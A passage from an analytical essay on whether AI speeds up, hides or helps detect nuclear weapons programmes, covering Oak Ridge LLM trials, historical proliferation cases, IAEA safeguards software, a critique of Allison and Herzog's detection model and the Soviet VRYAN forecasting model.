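A more recent check on all three comes from Oak Ridge, now a national laboratory. On 1 May 2025, 14 teams there tried ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on problems in civilian nuclear research. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. None of the projects was about weapons material, but some involved similar kinds of tasks.

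Anomaly-detection software learns from past data how machines normally run and raises an alarm when one behaves differently. Staff can then repair the machine before it breaks, which avoids lost production and ruined equipment. Many industries already use this software, and He and Degtyarev think nuclear plants could readily adopt it if their operators have the data. A newcomer would lack that data because a new plant has no record of normal running, and the plant is likely to have the most trouble in its early months.

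One Oak Ridge team tried something close to this, using acoustic and strain measurements to predict how far a material had degraded. Its predictions accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation, a strong result for a day's work, though it still needed extensive validation.

The same technique can spot cyberattacks, which could matter more to a government with a contested programme. Foreign sabotage has slowed enrichment before, as in 2010, when the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. If better monitoring made sabotage less effective, rivals would lose one way to delay the programme without bombing it.

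Optimisation aims to get more output, or less waste, from the equipment a plant already has. It needs measurements that link the plant's settings to its results, or a simulation checked against a real plant. Manufacturers and logistics companies have used it for years. The US Department of Energy hopes for far more from AI in civilian nuclear power. CounterPunch's *AI and Nuclear Proliferation* quotes the department's goals of building reactors at least twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than half. These goals concern reactors, whose operators have decades of records.

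A team at Oak Ridge used AI models to study how to raise the output of an existing type of power reactor. The models produced a sensible outline of the analysis but could not write working inputs for the export-controlled software the analysis required.

Automated discovery, the use of AI to find new methods or materials, has the most potential of the three, according to He and Degtyarev. It was also the least mature in 2023, when they found few applications ready even for feasibility research. Several specialists whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed worry that AI could discover new ways to enrich uranium, or help a state plan its research to avoid dead ends.

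There is little sign yet of AI inventing a new enrichment method. *Advancing Nuclear Physics with Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a review from September 2026, reports that nobody has yet demonstrated autonomous discovery of new nuclear laws. This is limited reassurance, because a new enrichment method would need only a clever use of known laws. The lack of data is probably the bigger obstacle. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from well over 100,000 published structures, and enrichment has no comparable public archive. An Oak Ridge team that asked AI for materials to withstand extreme conditions in fusion reactors got a useful ranking of known candidates but no truly novel alloy.

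Across the workshop, the models were good at summarising literature, finding gaps in it and planning experiments, including budgets. One team produced a concept paper in a few hours. But no team had production-ready code by the end of the day, and some models gave wrong physical values or faulty citations. Almeldein and colleagues say the biggest limitation was that the models could not use the laboratory's in-house data and restricted software.

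Models have become much better at writing software since May 2025, so the coding failures are already a poor guide to what current models can do. The missing data is a more lasting problem, at least for outsiders. A government that already runs an enrichment plant has its own records and could train an open-weight model on them in private. As with warhead design, the countries best placed to use AI are those that have already done much of the work. It is unclear how much time AI would save them, since the Oak Ridge workshop lasted one day and had no comparison group working without AI.

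### What holds programmes back

Whether such tools would bring a bomb closer depends on what slows programmes down, and scholars disagree about that.

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the US State Department, thinks the technical barrier has mostly gone. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies, and concludes that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that, by his count, 14 countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". The engineering tools needed were state of the art in the 1950s, and ordinary industry now uses far more advanced ones.

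If Kemp is right that most countries without a bomb could make fissile material and have chosen not to, their motives matter more than their technical ability, and AI can do little to make production easier. But running a plant with many centrifuges for years is much harder than building one that works. Some of the countries in his study, such as Italy and Sweden, built working centrifuges but never went on to build weapons, so their success is limited evidence of how long the remaining steps would have taken.

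Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, points out that nuclear weapons projects became slower even as the technology became easier to get. All seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched one between 1970 and 2012, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years.

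Hymans blames management, arguing that the early projects mostly gave their scientists professional autonomy, while many later ones belonged to authoritarian governments that tried to run research by fear and greed. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over the programme in the mid-1980s. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), he abruptly dropped the enrichment method that Iraq had been developing in favour of centrifuges. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, the head of the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so. He told Kamel one year, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and an expensive part cracked on its first test run.

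It is hard to see how AI would have helped. Planning software could have produced a realistic estimate of two years, but Obeidi already had one. AI might make a bad manager less damaging by letting fewer specialists do the work, so that the regime depends on the goodwill of fewer people. But each of them would then matter more, and Kamel would presumably have bullied them too.

Hymans's comparison rests on only ten successful projects, and other things besides management changed after 1970. Export controls and inspections tightened, although he replies that they became formidable only in the 1990s, some twenty years after the slowdown began. His answer on secrecy is weaker. Many later proliferators had to hide, and a programme that buys through middlemen and splits up its staff will be slow even with good managers. Iran's record is hard to interpret. It eventually enriched uranium far beyond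 its 2012 level, yet it had built no weapon when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. That may reflect technical difficulty, a deliberate choice to hedge, or both.

Kemp and Hymans disagree less than they seem to. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says knowing how to run a research and development programme is still "a hard part". He says Libya, and possibly Iraq, were held back by their own institutions. But he expects this to stop only a small subset of future proliferators, while Hymans thinks it explains most of the slowdown.

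Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that a state with a struggling programme may acquire somebody else's technology and still fail to use it or fit it into that programme. His main case is the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who stole centrifuge plans from a European company and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

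The plans Khan supplied were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped a simpler design of its own to follow them. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting centrifuge took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for programmes that developed a simple one themselves. In Libya, inspectors who arrived after Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003 found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. North Korea did better, largely because it chose a superior design and learned to make the parts itself. But its first nuclear test used plutonium, so Khan's network did not speed up its first bomb.

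AI seems better suited to this obstacle than to the one Hymans describes. Khan's customers had documents but nobody reliable to ask about them. An LLM could explain the general engineering, help adapt a process to local suppliers or suggest why a machine keeps failing. Allison and Herzog's point that commercial AI has spread competent users almost everywhere also gives this view some support. But the reasons behind a secret design are mostly secret too, and an LLM's plausible but wrong guess could mislead an inexperienced team for months. Montgomery expects AI's net effect to be small, because AI that speeds up a proliferator's prototyping could also help others identify the sites where that work happens.

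Here too, a hedger with good industry would probably gain more than a state like Libya.

### 3D-printed parts

Several of Shaw and colleagues' interviewees were seriously concerned that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make weapons-usable material easier to get. The policy concern is that a state could print some components of enrichment or reprocessing equipment instead of buying them from suppliers whom export authorities watch. The printer's instructions are digital files, which are far easier to send across a border than machinery. AI could help by adapting a part to the available printer or spotting defects during printing.

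Montgomery agrees that printing could produce some of these components but doubts that it would help a beginner much. Large parts are difficult to print, printing is slow, and skilled people still have to prepare the job and finish the part. Engineers also know less about how printed metal behaves over time than about how machined metal does. Governments already control some of the powders, though when he wrote they did not yet control the printers. He found no evidence that 3D printing had so far increased the risk of proliferation, and expected it to help existing nuclear powers more than new ones.

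Aires Tide, the American test vehicle, fits that expectation because weapons laboratories printed it with resources few states have. But the technology is improving, and civilian industries have good reason to make printed metal more dependable, so Montgomery's practical objections may be much weaker by the mid-2030s. A state with good printed parts would still have to assemble a plant and learn to run it.

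### A time budget

A simple calculation shows how much depends on where AI saves time. Let s be the share of a programme's critical path that consists of knowledge work, such as calculation, design and planning. The critical path is the chain of tasks that determines when the whole programme finishes. If AI makes the knowledge work k times faster and leaves everything else unchanged, the new total time, as a fraction of the old, is

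(1 − s) + s/k.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine.

If knowledge work takes up a quarter of a programme's time (s = 0.25) and AI makes that work ten times faster (k = 10), the new total is 0.75 + 0.025, or 0.775, of the original time. A ten-year programme would then take seven and three-quarter years. If AI did the knowledge work instantly, the programme would still take seven and a half years, only three months less than with the tenfold speed-up.

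| Assumed share of knowledge work (s) | Twice as fast (k = 2) | Ten times as fast (k = 10) | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

All of these inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates for a real country. The share of knowledge work matters a great deal and probably varies. It may be much higher for a state that has to find out for itself why its equipment keeps breaking than for one that copies a familiar process.

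The formula also assumes that speeding up the knowledge work speeds up the whole project. Speeding up warhead design often doesn't, because one team can design the warhead while another makes the material. Suppose material production takes six years, design takes three, and they start together. Even if AI cut the design time to almost nothing, the state would still wait six years for the material.

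AI might also speed up some of the physical work. If s stays at 0.25 and k at 10, and fault detection, optimisation and better planning make everything else 1.2 times as fast, the total becomes 0.75/1.2 + 0.25/10 = 0.65. The faster physical work takes a further 0.125 off the total, more than half of what the tenfold speedup in desk work saved. Industrial software could therefore shorten a nuclear timetable more than a highly capable chatbot, provided that the state has a plant and the data to train the software on.

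Even the smaller time savings could matter politically. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a state is most vulnerable while its programme is unfinished, so cutting a ten-year programme to eight would give its enemies two fewer years to notice and act. But if Hymans is right about bad management, some of those ten years are lost to duplicated work, impossible deadlines and changes of plan, and AI may not save that time.

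### AI's demand for electricity

AI could also encourage enrichment indirectly, by increasing demand for nuclear power. Data centres need a lot of steady power, and AI companies have turned to nuclear energy to get it. More reactors need more enriched fuel, which gives governments a reason, or at least a public justification, for building enrichment plants.

AI is increasing demand for electricity. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a critical study for the AI Now Institute, cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres' power demand will rise by 160 per cent by 2030, and AI companies' hopes for between five and fifty extra gigawatts by 2028. But a large conventional reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. At that pace, a project begun in 2026 would deliver power between 2036 and 2046. Smaller reactors are supposed to be quicker to build, but Guerra and Khlaaf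 count only five in operation and 62 still in design. AI can therefore change governments' energy plans in the early 2030s, but it will not have created much need for new enrichment by then.

The claim that states could use AI as a cover for nuclear programs is hard to support. In CounterPunch, the attorney David D'Amato argues that enthusiasm for AI offers "the perfect cover for many countries to fast-track nuclear programs", but he gives no example of a country that has done so. The argument does have a sound technical basis. Shaw and colleagues point out that fuelling a single large reactor takes far more enrichment work than making the material for one bomb. An enrichment plant that is small by commercial standards could therefore produce enough material for a small arsenal.

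But governments that want an enrichment plant have always been able to say they need electricity. AI makes that argument sound more urgent but not much more convincing, because most countries with reactors buy their fuel from a handful of foreign suppliers, and a government that insists on enriching its own still has to explain why. Saudi Arabia is the main country to watch, because its energy minister said in January 2025 that it would enrich uranium, and it is investing heavily in data centres. Its nuclear plans are much older than the AI boom, though, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman gave a blunter motive in 2018, when he said that Saudi Arabia would get a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

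The historical link between civilian reactors and weapons is also weaker than many people assume, according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. A civilian programme gives a country trained staff and equipment, but it also brings in inspectors and foreign suppliers and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. However, the article notes that several newcomers to nuclear energy, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, are in unstable regions and might have reasons to want a bomb. The Emirates have since started operating four reactors, after promising the United States in 2009 not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

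Guerra and Khlaaf warn of a different danger, which comes from the rush to approve new reactors. Companies and laboratories want to use LLMs to draft licensing documents, and the models would need access to sensitive nuclear data. If that data leaked, it could help states that lack the know-how to build a weapon. Guerra and Khlaaf present this as a possibility and cite no leak. Most licensing documents concern reactor safety and would be of limited use to someone trying to enrich uranium. But most newcomers lack plant data, and an AI system that collects it from many sites would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

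## Does AI help states hide a weapons programme, or expose it?

AI could change a weapons programme's chances of success by changing how likely other governments are to notice it, even if it doesn't speed up the work. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a weak state with no protector can get a bomb only if nobody notices until the work is finished. Inspectors and intelligence agencies now use AI to search more images and records than their staff could look through. But if AI lets a government run a programme with fewer people, purchases and buildings, inspectors and agencies will have less to find.

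### How secret programmes came to light

Allison and Herzog count four clear cases since 1991 in which outsiders uncovered secret nuclear work that had gone beyond basic research: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria.

IAEA inspectors learned the scale of Iraq's secret programme only after the country lost the Gulf War and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. In North Korea in 1992, the agency's samples did not match the government's declaration about its plutonium. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's undeclared enrichment and heavy-water sites in 2002. Israel found the Syrian reactor through its own intelligence and bombed it in 2007. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts from A.Q. Khan's network.

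A war, a laboratory analysis, an exile group and several intelligence services all helped expose these programmes, and only the North Korean case started with the inspectors' own measurements. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) also notes that some IAEA investigations of undeclared activity began with information from third parties. Software that searches shipping records might have exposed Khan's customers sooner. AI seems less likely to have helped with a defector's tip, except perhaps by making it quicker to check.

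The list also leaves out any programme that nobody found. If South Africa had never disclosed its bombs, the historical record would make detection look better than it was.

### Watching known sites

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The cameras run day and night, and someone has to review the footage.

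The clearest published gain from AI is in reducing how much material inspectors must review. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, built a tool for inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear safeguards authority. The centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool can cut the number of events needing close human review from 700 in six months to 11. Euratom is now introducing the tool across the EU.

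*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes how inspectors train models on surveillance images from nuclear sites. The sites look so different from one another that a single model would perform badly across all of them, so inspectors train a separate one for each camera and area of interest. They start with a general image-recognition model and add a small classifier that makes a yes-or-no judgement. Labelling thousands of images by hand would take too long, so the software selects the images whose labels would improve the classifier most, then copies the inspectors' answers to similar images.

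The fall from 700 events to 11 shows how much work the tool saves. Inspectors also need to know how often it misses something, but the announcement claims only that it still spots "everything that matters". A miss rate is hard to establish when the relevant events are rare. If the software caught all 11 genuine events in a trial, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a long-run miss rate of almost a quarter. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one per cent would take about 300 genuine events without a miss. Even then, nearly all the events would be routine movements of equipment, because inspectors have hardly any footage of a real diversion.

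Newer tools let inspectors search footage by typing what they want to find. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) tried this during a training exercise, processing the images overnight and showing the results on the last day. The participants liked it, which is encouraging but is little evidence of accuracy.

AI can also help identify nuclear material from the gamma rays it gives off. *Machine Learning technique for isotopic determination of radioisotopes using HPGe γ-ray spectra* (2023) found that algorithms estimated plutonium's isotopic content very well when the test objects resembled the training objects. But most algorithms trained on spheres did much worse on cylinders, with average errors of 0.10 to 0.15. The researchers dealt with this by training on all the shapes together. That works if they can list in advance what inspectors might encounter, but inspectors often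 do not know the shape or surroundings of the material they are measuring.

Open Nuclear Network's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards* describes software that traced separated plutonium to one of nine reactor types with high accuracy. If investigators had a sample, this could help them work out where it came from.

### Looking for unknown sites

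Cameras and seals are no use at a site that a government has not declared. Satellite images are the obvious alternative, and the IAEA relies on them more and more. Parada and colleagues put its purchases at 556 images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023.

Software helps mainly through change detection, which compares two images of the same place taken at different times and marks the differences. Analysts can then check whether a new building matches what the government has declared. Some sensors also detect steam or warm water leaving a plant, which analysts can use to estimate how much it is operating.

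But an AI model needs examples to learn from, and there have been very few secret nuclear sites. Experts must also label each image, which is slow. One response is to generate artificial examples. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* presents Limbo, a set of real and computer-generated images of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. Generating images suits a standard industrial container, but nobody can generate a reliable image of a secret facility without knowing what it will look like.

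Allison and Herzog say that combining AI with satellites that measure heat shows early promise, but that automatic detection is still difficult because states deliberately obscure the signs. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which reports on a workshop with 30 outside experts, recommends that the agency develop its own benchmarks for satellite analysis. Until it has them, there is little basis for estimating how many hidden sites the software would find.

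Governments could also forge satellite images, either to hide their own activity or to incriminate a rival. Faked pictures are older than AI. Parada and colleagues mention a Swedish agency that put trees and fields over a government headquarters on aerial photographs. AI makes forgery easier, but it can also look for signs of tampering, and analysts can buy a picture of the same place from another satellite company for comparison.

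Inspectors can also look for signs of a weapons programme in public documents. The IAEA has software that continuously gathers web pages, scientific papers and news for its analysts to review. It has also built prototypes that use machine learning to rank new documents by relevance and sort them by the stage of nuclear work they concern. Intelligence agencies don't publish success rates for the software that searches trade and shipping records, and they may not have reliable figures because there are so few known smuggling networks to test it against.

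Monitoring for nuclear tests is more reliable, because earthquakes and past explosions provide plenty of data. The test-ban organisation combines measurements of seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactive material to tell the two apart. It aims to detect at least 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions. But a test comes very late for non-proliferation, because by then the state has made its fissile material and built a device. A state can also build bombs without a confirmed test, as South Africa did.

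AI therefore helps inspectors most at sites they already know about. It also makes the search for unknown sites cheaper and broader, but how well it finds them is largely unmeasured.

### Convincing other governments

When software finds something suspicious, the IAEA still has to convince the governments it reports to, some of which will defend the accused state. That may be hard, because it is often unclear why a machine-learning model reached its answer. Sandia National Laboratories' *Applied machine learning for next generation nuclear safeguards* states that machine-learning methods can outperform traditional ones, which are already proven, but are harder to interpret.

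The IAEA's workshop report says AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. According to Citizen Portal, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, publicly rejected the idea that the IAEA blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform". He said that AI only helps sort sources and that inspectors draw the conclusions.

This sensible division of labour makes a finding easier to defend, but it also limits how much AI can speed up detection. If software flags a building, the agency must still find other evidence and persuade the government to let inspectors in, or persuade other governments that a refusal is suspicious. AI that leads analysts to a document they can show to others is more useful for this than AI that produces a suspicion score. Some of the text tools that interest the IAEA look up relevant documents before an LLM writes an answer, so that analysts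 can check the sources.

Validation causes further delay. A test can overstate a model's accuracy if information from the test data leaks into the model's development, and a model that worked last year may do worse after a plant changes its routine. Each false alarm also takes inspectors' time and reduces their credibility somewhat. Safeguards data is also confidential, so the agency can't simply send it to a commercial AI service. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* still lists AI analytics and better cameras among the capabilities for which it is seeking support.

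### The case that AI helps programmes hide

Allison and Herzog mainly worry that AI will make a weapons programme smaller. If simulations and LLMs replace some specialists, fewer people will know about the programme. If a state can make parts itself, intelligence agencies will have fewer foreign purchases to trace. Allison and Herzog call tools that make a weapon easier to build or hide "proliferation-enabling technologies", and tools that make a secret programme easier to find "detection-enhancing technologies".

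They also think the two kinds develop at different speeds. Companies improve AI continuously because customers pay for it. Detection tools have a few government buyers and have tended to improve after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of Khan's network led governments to combine trade and shipping data. A promising detection algorithm may sit unused for years while officials argue about sovereignty, commercial secrecy and testing.

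Many of the experts interviewed for Shaw and colleagues' study share some of this concern. The interviews suggest that new technology is undermining confidence that outsiders can find secret weapons programmes. But the same study also describes a world where hiding is becoming much harder. SpaceX alone has more than 8,000 satellites in orbit, whereas governments operated fewer than 500 in the 1990s, and a phone can exchange as many as 200 pieces of data with a mobile mast. Most people leave this kind of data trail, which makes it harder to hide the staff a weapons programme needs.

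There is no public example of a state using AI to hide a nuclear programme. This is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help concealment, since a successful case would not be public, but it means the argument that AI does help is mostly a forecast from general AI progress. The commercial market also helps detection more than Allison and Herzog's contrast suggests. Satellite companies and AI developers also sell to those looking for hidden programmes, and Euratom's video tool started from a ready-made image model.

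Whether AI does more to hide or expose a weapons programme probably depends on the stage. Enrichment and reprocessing still need plants and materials that AI cannot replace, and more satellites make those plants easier to watch. Weaponisation was already hard to see, and it involves more of the desk work that AI can do. A hedging state that enriches uranium openly has little need to hide a plant and could benefit most from a smaller weapons team.

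### Allison and Herzog's model

To see how the race might go, Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model around what they call the Relative Advantage Index. P(t) stands for how well a proliferator can evade detection in year t, and D(t) for how well the rest of the world can detect it. The index is the difference:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t).

In 2025, the starting year, P is 20 and D is 50, so the index is −30. The points have no physical unit and reflect the common view that detectors are currently well ahead.

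P then follows an S-curve, growing quickly at first and levelling off at 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)).

The growth rate g has three values. In the "Limited AI" case, P initially doubles about every 36 months. In "Disruptive AI" it doubles every 25 months, the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3, and in "Transformative AI" every seven months. D rises in steps, from 50 to 55 in year three and 59 in year seven. In an alternative with heavy investment, called a "moonshot", D rises to 62 in year one, 72 in year three and 82 in year six.

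The index determines the probability that outsiders detect an attempt:

probability of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI)).

The probability of detection is close to 100 per cent when the index is very negative. When the index is very positive, the probability falls to a floor of 10 per cent, because there is always some chance of a leak or a lucky find. With heavy investment, 0.6 replaces 0.4, so the probability changes more sharply with the index.

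Finally, states worldwide begin 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every twenty years. R, the expected number of undetected attempts, is this rate multiplied by the probability of escaping detection, summed over ten years. The table shows R and the year in which P overtakes D for each case.

| Growth of P | P overtakes D, ordinary detection | R, ordinary detection | P overtakes D, heavy investment | R, heavy investment |
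|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 10.3 years | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 7.2 years | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 1.4 years | 0.39 |

The probability of at least one undetected attempt in the decade is 1 − e^(−R), so an R of 0.40 means a 33 per cent chance. Heavy investment almost removes the risk if AI progresses slowly, halves it in the middle case and barely reduces it in the fastest case.

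Allison and Herzog then assume that more governments attempt a weapons programme once P is far enough ahead of D, raising the rate of attempts to as much as four times its original level. On the fastest path, R rises to 1.44 and the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 76 per cent. With heavy investment, R rises to 0.90 and the chance is 59 per cent.

### Testing the model

The paper's second equation, the first version of its detection formula, has the wrong sign in the exponent, so that better concealment would make detection more likely. An appendix repeats the error. The fifth equation has the intended sign and the published results fit it, so the error does not affect the main figures.

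The shape of the detection formula matters much more. At an index of −10, outsiders detect 98 per cent of attempts, and at +10 they detect 12 per cent. The index covers this range quickly in most of the cases, so the model behaves almost like a switch. Before P overtakes D, nearly every attempt fails. Afterwards, roughly 90 per cent escape. Without the opportunity effect, therefore,

R ≈ 0.05 × 0.90 × (years in which P exceeds D) = 0.045 × (years in which P exceeds D).

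With ordinary detection, P is ahead for about 3.7, 5.6 and 8.9 of the ten years. The shortcut gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40, almost exactly the published results. So the simulation's results depend almost entirely on when one assumed curve crosses another.

Allison and Herzog chose the steepness of the switch to match the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90 per cent of significant diversions. But in their formula, the probability of detection reaches 90 per cent at an index of about −5. At the starting value of −30, detection is practically certain, which is hard to reconcile with the history of Iraq or South Africa.

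The reassuring result for slow AI progress also depends on the model stopping after ten years. Allison and Herzog state that, with heavy investment, detectors would stay ahead indefinitely in the Limited AI case, but P passes 82 about four months after the ten years end. If nobody improved detection again, R would be about 0.2 by year fifteen.

Heavy investment fails against fast AI because of the numbers Allison and Herzog chose. P can reach 120, while D peaks at 59, or 82 with the investment, so P must overtake D if it grows fast enough. On the fastest path, the extra spending delays this by only four months. The ceiling of 120 is meant to reflect physical limits that even excellent AI cannot remove, such as the difficulty of producing material. Those limits are a good reason to doubt that P could rise so far above D. If the ceiling were 70, D with the investment would exceed P from year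 three onwards, however fast AI improved. Allison and Herzog varied the ceiling to check their results, but only between 100 and 140, always above the best detection they considered.

The pace of P is just as uncertain. General AI progress has recently been faster than the fastest path assumes, with doubling times closer to four months than seven on some measures. Using a four-month doubling time raises R only from 0.40 to about 0.42, because P already overtakes D so early. The fastest path, taken literally, would have put proliferators ahead during 2026. But doubling the length of coding tasks that AI can complete doesn't halve the visibility of an enrichment plant. Bajema and Zarka found few historical cases or datasets on AI and weapons programmes, and they describe the current change as an evolution, not yet a revolution.

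The assumption that detection improves in steps has a little more support. The IAEA's purchases of satellite images roughly doubled in 2019, stayed nearly flat from 2021 to 2023 and were much higher by 2025. That looks like a rise in steps, but the number of images is only a rough guide to what analysts find in them.

The opportunity effect rests on the least evidence. On the fastest path, detection is at its 10 per cent floor for most of the decade, with or without heavy investment, so the rise in R from 0.40 to 1.44 comes from the assumption that more states will try. Heavy investment lowers R to 0.90 mostly by keeping the gap smaller, which discourages attempts, and hardly helps to catch anyone. Real governments may well behave like this, but Allison and Herzog acknowledge that they based these settings on plausibility, not precedent.

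By their own formula, raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 per cent would cut the chance of escaping detection from 90 to 85 per cent. In the fastest cases, this would lower R by about 6 per cent, not by half as they claim.

The model also gives each attempt a single chance of detection, although real programmes last for years. If the 10 per cent floor were a yearly chance, outsiders would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of detecting a ten-year programme. If AI shortened the programme to seven and three-quarter years, as in the earlier time-budget example, this would fall to about 56 per cent. So AI could help a programme stay hidden simply by shortening it, though even poor detection would catch many slow programmes. Early detection matters most, because rivals can do less about a programme that is nearly complete.

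Allison and Herzog make several of these reservations themselves. They describe the index as a heuristic for clarifying what is at stake, not a tool for prediction. They hold alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics constant, and they note that real decisions to seek a bomb are not independent of each other. The model is valuable as a heuristic because it shows that the timing of better detection can matter a great deal, and that detection alone may not be enough if concealment improves very quickly. But its results are not good evidence that the chance of an undetected attempt is 33 per cent, or any other particular figure.

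### Data that would improve the estimates

Blind trials could provide better numbers for D. One team would add realistic signs of nuclear work to real satellite, trade or video data, and another would look for them without knowing how many there were. The trials would measure the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the time each search took. Separate figures for enrichment, reprocessing and weaponisation would be more useful than one index, because a satellite that can find a reactor may not help find a small laboratory.

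For P, researchers could compare teams doing civilian engineering projects with and without AI, and record how many specialists, purchases and months each team needed. These measurements would at least replace an abstract index with things an intelligence agency can look for.

Estimating the attempt rate depends more on history than on technology. Allison and Herzog reach 0.05 a year partly by assuming that each of ten technically advanced states has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme in any year. They also check this figure against the four known cases, which were discovered over 34 years and give a rate of about 0.12 a year. Leaving out Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began before 1991, lowers the rate to 0.06. Iran's enrichment work also began before 1991, and leaving it out as well lowers the rate to 0.03. R is proportional to the attempt rate, so these choices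 alone could halve or double R.

It is also hard to estimate how many programmes go undiscovered from a count of those that were discovered. Historians could improve the estimate by recording, for every known programme, when it began, when outsiders first suspected it and when they had proof. South Africa's programme, which the United States only suspected, would be especially informative.

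## How reliable are AI forecasts of nuclear threats?

A threat forecast is an estimate of what another government will do. This is harder to observe than the hidden plants that detection software looks for, because a government's intentions don't show up in satellite photographs. Intelligence agencies have always made such forecasts, usually in words. The Soviet Union began using a computer to produce numerical ones more than forty years ago, which is still one of the few real cases to learn from.

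### From indicators to a probability

Analysts start by choosing indicators, which are things they expect to change before the event. For an attack, these might be cancelled leave for missile crews or unusual fuel deliveries to air bases. They then gather data on each indicator and combine the readings into one score:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the reading of one indicator, and each w is the weight it gets. The constant b sets the score when every indicator is normal, so it should be very low for a rare event. A standard formula then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

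p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Experts can judge how much weight to give each piece of evidence, or a machine-learning program can learn the weights from past cases by adjusting them until its probabilities fit what happened. An LLM instead takes in news and reports and produces a probability, but nobody can read off how much weight each piece of evidence got. In either case, an analyst decides whether to pass the forecast up to a leader, who may see only one line of it.

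A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes.

Engineers have the most data for warning of an attack already under way, at least on its physical aspects. Radars and satellites have recorded many missile tests and space launches, and missiles follow known laws of motion. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing for SIPRI in 2025, say that AI may do very well at predicting where a missile will land but may fail when it has to infer intentions from actions. Engineers can test a warning system against real launches and false alarms, but not against a large nuclear attack, because no country has ever recorded one.

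Forecasting a war is harder, but there are still many past cases. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which keeps the standard academic count, recorded 61 armed conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, most of them civil wars. Nuclear-armed states have very rarely fought each other. The main examples are the Soviet-Chinese border clashes of 1969 and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025.

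Forecasts of whether a state will build a bomb have by far the least data to draw on. Narang counts only 19 states that tried, spread over eight decades. The records are also unreliable, because a government that is hedging may never make a clear decision, and a state that hides its programme well may never be found out. An AI model trained on those records would treat a state with an undiscovered programme as one that had none.

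### The Soviet computer model

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed a computer model to measure the "correlation of forces", the overall balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives the fullest public account of the model. The US government declassified most of the review in 2015.

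The model, called VRYAN from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", went into use in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling group, that the balance of power with the United States had become too complicated to assess without it. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might be tempted to strike first if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they thought they could see an attack coming by measuring the balance.

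VRYAN reportedly contained 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it new data. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

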